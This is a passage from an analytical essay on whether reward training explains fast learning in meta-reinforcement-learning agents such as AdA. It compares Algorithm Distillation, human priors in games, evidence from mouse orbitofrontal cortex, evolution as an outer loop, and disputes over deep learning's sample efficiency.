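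The records have to show learning. When the researchers trained the same kind of transformer only on expert play, it failed to learn new tasks in most of the tests. The transformer trained on records of learning needed a memory of two to four attempts to learn nearly as well as possible. The researchers also made it learn faster by keeping only every tenth attempt from one set of records. The transformer then imitated a learner that seemed to improve faster than the real one, and it learned new tasks with less experience than the original algorithm had needed.

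These tasks are very simple. *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's In-context RL paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an agent in the dark room only needs to wander around until it finds the reward and then go back to the same place. The post also suggests that expert records fail because they contain only successes, so the transformer gets no examples of how to respond when an attempt earns nothing. This is a fair warning against calling the result a general learning algorithm. But the RL² agent solved the same tasks and may have used the same strategy, so the criticism doesn't show that reward has a special role in producing fast learners.

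A more serious reservation is that most of the records came from learners that had been trained on reward, so reward was still indirectly part of the explanation. The exception is a game with ten levers and 100 pulls, in which the records came from UCB, a hand-written rule. There the transformer became a fast learner without any training on reward at either stage, though it still received rewards as input. It also coped better than RL² when the rewards came mostly from odd-numbered levers in training but mostly from even-numbered ones in the test. The transformer did nearly as well as UCB, probably because UCB has no preference between odd and even levers to imitate, while training on reward encourages an agent to acquire one.

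Later methods drop the learning histories. Lee, Xie and colleagues, in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023), trained a transformer to predict the best action directly, which requires knowing the best action for the training tasks. Others mix the two kinds of signal. According to *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the Decision Importance Transformer imitates recorded actions but gives more weight to those that seem better than average, which lets it learn from poor records.

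Language models are even further from reward, because text prediction doesn't require any record of an agent earning reward. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, tested Meta's Llama 3 70B on three reinforcement learning tasks presented as text. They found signs that the network uses temporal-difference learning, a method that adjusts a prediction of future reward by the error in the last one. AdA's curriculum uses the same kind of error to choose tasks. The model may have picked up the method from the many descriptions in human text of people learning from success and failure, but it did so by predicting words.

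These learners and AdA trained on different signals, but they all had training data that varied from case to case and a memory that let them use what they had just seen. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) calls the distribution of histories the critical design variable in Algorithm Distillation. A model may learn to adapt to change if tasks change partway through the records, but may otherwise learn to keep relying on whatever worked before. The small prediction problems also suggest that fast learning can come from varied data and memory, since networks became near-ideal learners on them without reward.

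Reward is therefore not necessary to produce a fast learner. The hypothesis says only that reward is enough, so this does not refute it. But it weakens the case that reward explains AdA's speed, because a varied set of tasks and a suitable memory can have much the same effect with a different training signal.

Reward still has an advantage where there is nothing good to imitate. Silver and colleagues argue that learning from a fixed set of data is enough only for problems already largely solved in that data. A record of squirrels collecting nuts, for example, is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. Algorithm Distillation has this limitation, since somebody first has to run a competent learner on every training task. AdA's teacher started without any record of a competent learner, and the outer loop still produced a way to learn. There is also some evidence that reward produces better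 learners. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a study in which training on reward gave a better policy than imitation in tasks with safety constraints.

Researchers could test more directly whether reward produced the fast learner by using the free grid version of XLand, where Nikulin and colleagues have already tested agents trained on recorded learning histories. The remaining step is to train the same transformer on the same tasks with reward, using a similar amount of experience, and compare how much each version improves from one attempt to the next. If the reward-trained version learned new tasks much faster, reward would deserve more credit than the present evidence supports.

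## Should outer-loop experience count against the learner?

A fast learner's experience has a marginal count, which covers only the new task, and a total count, which covers everything since the learner began. For a neural network, that means since its weights were random. AdA's marginal count is a few minutes of play, and its total count is about 530 years, including its teacher's experience.

The right count depends on the question. Someone who owns a trained robot and wants to know how soon it will be useful in a new kitchen needs the marginal count, while a company deciding whether to train such a robot needs the total. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019) uses the marginal count when it calls meta-trained networks sample-efficient, since it studies them mainly in the inner loop, after extensive outer-loop training.

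Comparisons with people often mix the two counts. In the old Atari comparison, the agent's 40 days of play started from random weights, while the human's two hours came after a whole life of other experience. The result depends heavily on where the count starts:

| Start of the count | AdA | A 25-year-old player |
|---|---|---|
| The new task | About five minutes | About five minutes |
| Random weights, or birth | About 530 years | 25 years |
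| The evolution of brains | About 530 years, plus what its designers knew | Hundreds of millions of years of selection |

AdA has had about 21 times as much experience as the player has had since birth, and it has far fewer skills. But if evolution counts too, the player has had much more experience than AdA. Anyone who makes the objection from slow learning therefore has to justify starting the count at birth, and whether that is justified depends on where the speed of human learning comes from.

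### What people bring to a new game

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people rely on what they already know. They built a platform game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and a pink monster. They changed how the game looked without changing its layout, its reward or the shortest route to the door. A new group of 120 people played each version and were told nothing about the goal.

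| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects appear as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space is disguised and no two platforms look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks everywhere hide the real objects | 7.7 | 20.2 |
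| All these kinds of visual cue are missing | 20 | 40 |

In the last version, players moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. The 20-minute average probably understates the difficulty, since it leaves out people who quit.

Dubey and colleagues tested whether the altered pictures were simply harder to see by training a reinforcement learning agent on similar versions of a smaller game. Hiding what the objects were, where they were or which surfaces could support the player made no significant difference to the agent, but it needed nearly twice as many steps when similar things no longer looked alike. The researchers attribute this to the agent's convolutional network, which treats the same visual pattern in the same way wherever it appears. Designers build this prior into the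 network, so an agent can have it even with random weights.

The experiment shows that priors explain much of human speed, but not that they explain all of it. In an early test with another small game, people needed about 3,000 key presses and the agent about 4 million, a ratio of roughly 1,300 to one. When new textures hid the meaning of the objects, people needed 6,500 and the agent still needed about 4 million, a ratio of around 600 to one. These players still knew that things fall, that the left arrow moves a character left and that games have goals. The remaining gap could come from such knowledge or from a better way of learning, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

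In a 2026 LessWrong discussion of the post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, one commenter points to a system that learned Atari-style games nearly as efficiently as people. Its designers had given it human-like assumptions about objects, physics, agents and goals. Another commenter objects that this was not a deep learning system. That objection matters if the question is what neural networks can do, but much less if the question is how valuable a good prior is.

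Some human priors appear very early. According to studies that Dubey and colleagues cite, infants expect objects to move as connected wholes by two months and start grouping things by similarity at three to five months. They recognise individual objects quickly and accurately only at about 18 to 24 months. Removing the priors that appear earliest also slowed the players most. Evolution may have supplied part of these early priors, but a child has plenty of time to learn the later ones.

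A strong prior can also mislead people, as one misled AdA about where to look for the yellow cube. In another game, a robot could walk to a princess or explore space that looked empty but contained hidden rewards. Thirty people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random earned almost four times as much reward.

### Slow and fast learning in the brain

If how fast a person learns depends on slow learning earlier in life, the brain should contain something like an outer and an inner loop. In 2018, Wang and others proposed that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, works like a recurrent meta-RL agent. *Advanced Reinforcement Learning and Its Connections with Brain Neuroscience* describes the slow process as adjusting the connections in this area. The process would use dopamine, which many neuroscientists think signals the difference between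 expected and actual reward.

*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) lists several findings that the model explains. People learn faster when their surroundings change more often, animals appear to plan in the two-step task, and Harlow's monkeys got better at learning with each new pair of objects. Artificial agents had shown the same patterns in the earlier experiments. But researchers knew these facts about people and animals before they proposed the model, so experiments on the brain are a stronger test.

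Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023) ran such an experiment on mice, reported in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*. The orbitofrontal cortex is part of the prefrontal cortex. Thirsty mice chose between two spouts by licking left or right. One spout was more likely to receive water (for example, 60% against 10%), and the probabilities changed without a signal every 60 to 80 choices. Over weeks of training, the mice learned to choose whichever side had recently given more water.

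The researchers then interfered with the orbitofrontal cortex in two ways:

- **Blocking lasting change.** A light-activated protein stopped connections between neurons from growing stronger. When the researchers switched it on after every choice for 30 daily sessions, the mice were slower to learn to use past rewards. In mice that were already experts, it made no detectable difference.
- **Silencing activity.** When the researchers briefly shut down the area before a choice, expert mice largely stopped taking past rewards into account. The effect mostly disappeared by the next choice.

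So learning the skill depended on lasting changes in the connections, while using it from one choice to the next depended on ongoing activity. An RL² agent has the same division between its weights and its hidden state. Hattori and colleagues also trained small recurrent networks on the task, changing their weights only after each session of 500 choices. Over training, the networks' signals about the value of each choice became stronger and more stable, much as some of the mice's signals did.

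The mice match the networks only in part. The protein blocks only one type of lasting change, so another type could contribute to fast learning. It also delayed the slow learning but did not prevent it. Both the networks and the mice learned to follow recent rewards, but only the networks exploited the fact that water stayed at a spout until the mouse collected it. The mice also practised only one kind of task, so the experiment does not show how a brain becomes quick to learn many kinds.

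*Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* reports another resemblance. While macaques chose between two pictures, activity in their orbitofrontal cortex alternated between representing the value of one and the value of the other, and a meta-RL agent reproduced this pattern. This resemblance is weaker evidence than the mouse experiment, because different learning processes could produce similar activity.

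The slow learning in these mice took weeks, so an animal's own life includes something like an outer loop. A total count of a person's experience should then include at least childhood. It is harder to decide whether it should also include evolution.

### Is evolution an outer loop?

Silver and colleagues describe natural selection as maximising fitness and treat reproductive success as one possible reward. They suggest that this reward may explain the brain a baby starts with, and that trial-and-error learning from an internal reward may then explain how it becomes an adult brain. These two stages correspond fairly well to the outer and inner loops.

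Gwern argues in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* that in many systems, a slow process that selects by final results shapes a faster one that relies on more convenient signals. If a company's only feedback were whether it went bankrupt, it would have a single bit of information to guide millions of decisions. Companies therefore watch quicker signals, such as the number of daily users, and bankruptcy eventually removes the companies that choose bad signals. Reproduction similarly gives feedback at most a few times in a lifetime, but over many generations it can produce a brain that reacts in a split second. Gwern counts meta-learning as another example.

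One difference is that evolution can specify much less of the learner than AdA's outer loop, which sets every weight individually. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each holding at most 2 bits, for a total of at most 6 billion bits. AdA's 353 million weights hold about as much if each takes 16 bits. But the human brain has about 150 trillion connections, according to the post on the sample efficiency gap, so the genome has only one bit for every 25,000 connections, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador pointed out this limit in 2019.

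Evolution therefore cannot have stored anything like a fully trained network in the genes. It could store rules for growing a brain, some useful biases and a way of learning, but experience had to supply most of the detail. This is a reason to start counting the learner's experience near birth, though not a decisive one, because compact rules can be very valuable. For example, the code for a learning algorithm may fit on a page even if researchers took decades to find it.

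The two outer processes also differ in how much they learn from each life. Selection acts on an animal's whole life and does not identify which actions helped it to reproduce. AdA's outer loop can receive a reward at every step, 7.5 times per second, and uses these rewards to make particular actions more or less likely. A year of evolution should therefore produce much less learning than a year of AdA's training, so the hundreds of millions of years in the table exaggerate how much preparation people have had.

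Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the two processes are too different for evolution to tell us much about AI. The "sharp left turn" is a sudden jump in AI abilities that some people predict because human abilities grew quickly after a long period of slow evolution. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Evolution then takes one step, and the animal dies and loses everything it learned.

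In Pope's account, humans partly escaped this waste through culture. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns survives, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. AI developers avoid the waste from the start, because they use most of their computation to train one large model and keep the result.

This describes a large language model better than it describes AdA. The training program clears AdA's memory after every session, so, like evolution, it discards what the inner learner found out about the task. But it wastes much less than evolution does, because a session lasts at most 1,800 steps and the outer loop can learn from all of them before they are gone.

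Pope also doubts that two-level AI training uses computation efficiently, and cites a study in which MAML performed about as well after researchers removed almost all the computation from its inner loop. MAML's performance in that study came mostly from knowledge already in the weights. That cannot be true of AdA on most of its test tasks, where its results improved from one attempt to the next.

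A published reply disputes Pope's account of evolution. Many animals pass on some of what they learn through teaching and imitation, and beavers leave their dams to their young. If such channels between generations were already common, a new one may not explain why human abilities grew so quickly. The reply suggests that culture mattered because it started a new search, in which ideas such as the use of fire could spread and improve much faster than genes. It concludes that we understand this change too poorly to draw firm lessons for AI.

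Whichever account is right, culture makes it even harder to count a person's total experience. A teenager who takes driving lessons benefits from what other people learned about cars, roads and teaching. Pope compares culture to distillation, and AdA's total includes its teacher's experience. Applying the same rule to people would mean adding the experience of their parents and teachers, and of everyone those people learned from, and no one has a principled way to do that.

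### A dispute about learning to drive

An alternative is to give a machine roughly the same earlier experience as a person and compare how quickly each then learns something new. The 2026 dispute on LessWrong centres on this test. A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours, while self-driving systems train on billions of miles of data. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that most of this apparent gap comes from unfair comparisons, because the teenager has already spent nearly two decades learning about the world.

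The author also considers scale important. Larger networks usually need less data to reach the same performance, and a brain is much larger than the networks in cars. The computer in a current Tesla has room for about 32 billion weights at 4 bits each. If a connection in the brain is equivalent to about one weight, the brain is nearly 5,000 times as large. Other factors include that the brain probably plans using a learned model of the world, and that evolution supplied it with rewards such as curiosity. The author expects most further gains in sample efficiency to require more computation.

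There is a limit to how much data scale alone can save. Researchers often approximate a language model's prediction error as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. When developers divide a fixed amount of computation between N and D in the best way, the last two terms are roughly equal. An infinitely large network would remove the term with N, so the term with D could double without increasing the error. With β at about 1/3, this reduces the data needed by a factor of 2³, or 8. A commenter in *Scaling hypothesis 2: are humans just more over-parameterized?* likewise puts the saving at about a factor of ten, against a gap with people of between a thousand and a million. If these estimates hold, priors or better algorithms have to explain most of the gap.

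Steven Byrnes, who gave the earlier songbird example, replied in the comments. He agrees that it is unfair to compare 30 hours of driving practice with a self-driving company's entire data set. But he says that no existing general-purpose algorithm could spend 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then learn to drive at a human level in 30 hours with minimal instruction. He argues that if one existed, somebody would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what the self-driving companies did. He concludes that the brain can do things that no current algorithm can, even with the same data.

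The author concedes that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing but doubts they will look very different from existing ones. The resulting network, the author adds, might be too large for a car. The author gives a probability of about 60% to a narrower claim, that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, an existing agent that plans with a learned model, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving.

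That prediction does not meet Byrnes's challenge, because two years of continuous driving is about 17,500 hours, nearly 600 times the teenager's 30. If all experience counts, however, an agent that started from random weights would have had much less than the teenager, though it would only be able to drive. The two sides therefore disagree less about the facts than it seems. The author's agent would be efficient in its total experience, while Byrnes asks for broad earlier learning that lets an agent pick up a new skill with little practice.

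They also disagree about how to measure a child's experience. The author estimates that by age 12, a child's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as the largest open collections of training text contain. Byrnes replies that people blind from birth, and even deafblind people, are about as intelligent as everyone else. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* similarly notes that deaf and blind people often have a normal ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The number of bits reaching the senses is evidently a poor measure of useful experience.

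Byrnes's challenge is the better test for meta-RL because it limits both kinds of experience. AdA does not come close to passing it, since it trained for far longer than 18 years and nobody has shown it learning anything quickly outside XLand. This failure reflects the narrowness of XLand more than a limit of reward, because no one has run an outer loop on experience as varied as a childhood.

### Can the hypothesis still fail a test?

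A defender of reward who never counts outer-loop experience can explain away any slow learner. If an agent needs a billion steps, the defender can call those steps the outer loop. If the trained agent then fails on a new task, the defender can say that its outer loop was too short or its training tasks were too narrow. The hypothesis makes this easy because Silver and colleagues define a good agent as one that succeeds at maximising reward, "perhaps using as-yet-undiscovered algorithms". An agent that lacks an ability it needs to maximise reward is therefore not a good one, so its failure does not count against the hypothesis.

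This charge is fair for part of the hypothesis. If earning the most reward requires an ability, then any agent that earns the most reward must have it, and no experiment could show otherwise. But the claim that rich environments and simple rewards require most of the abilities we call intelligence could be false. The theory of meta-RL makes small-scale predictions that could also be false. Lange and Sprekeler calculated when learning would lose more reward than it gained, and their agents could have gone on exploring under those conditions but did not.

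AdA's weights are innate only for the inner loop, so researchers can still measure how much experience the outer loop needed and what it produced. Calling everything in the weights innate without this qualification would also put the most important part of the result in the one category for which Silver and colleagues offer no test. They say that an environment's demand for innate knowledge "cannot be operationalised", because such knowledge comes before experience.

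Three conditions would make the claim about fast learning testable:

1. **A fixed outer budget.** The researchers decide in advance how many steps the outer loop may use, including those of any teacher and of the runs they use to choose settings. The Atari test with 100,000 steps per game already has a limit of this kind, though it starts a new agent for each game. In the BabyLM challenge, language models train on at most 100 million words, about as many as a child has heard by the age of 13.
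2. **Held-out kinds of task.** New mazes or new combinations of familiar rules are not enough. Ideally, someone other than the designers would choose the test tasks after training has ended, so that nobody could shape the training around them.
3. **A prediction made beforehand.** It should state how well the agent will do after a given number of attempts, and what result would count as a failure.

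For example, researchers could train an agent with an outer loop of 125 billion steps in an XLand-like world where no task requires using one object to push another, then test it on 20 tasks that do. They might predict that by the eighth attempt, the agent's median score will reach 80% of the score of people who had the same number of attempts. AdA's failure on Spacer Tool suggests that a similar agent would fall short.

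If the agent failed, a defender could still say that ten times the budget would be enough. That would be a new prediction, and repeated failures at larger budgets would count heavily against the practical claim. They would not refute the possibility claim, which successes on narrower tasks already support.
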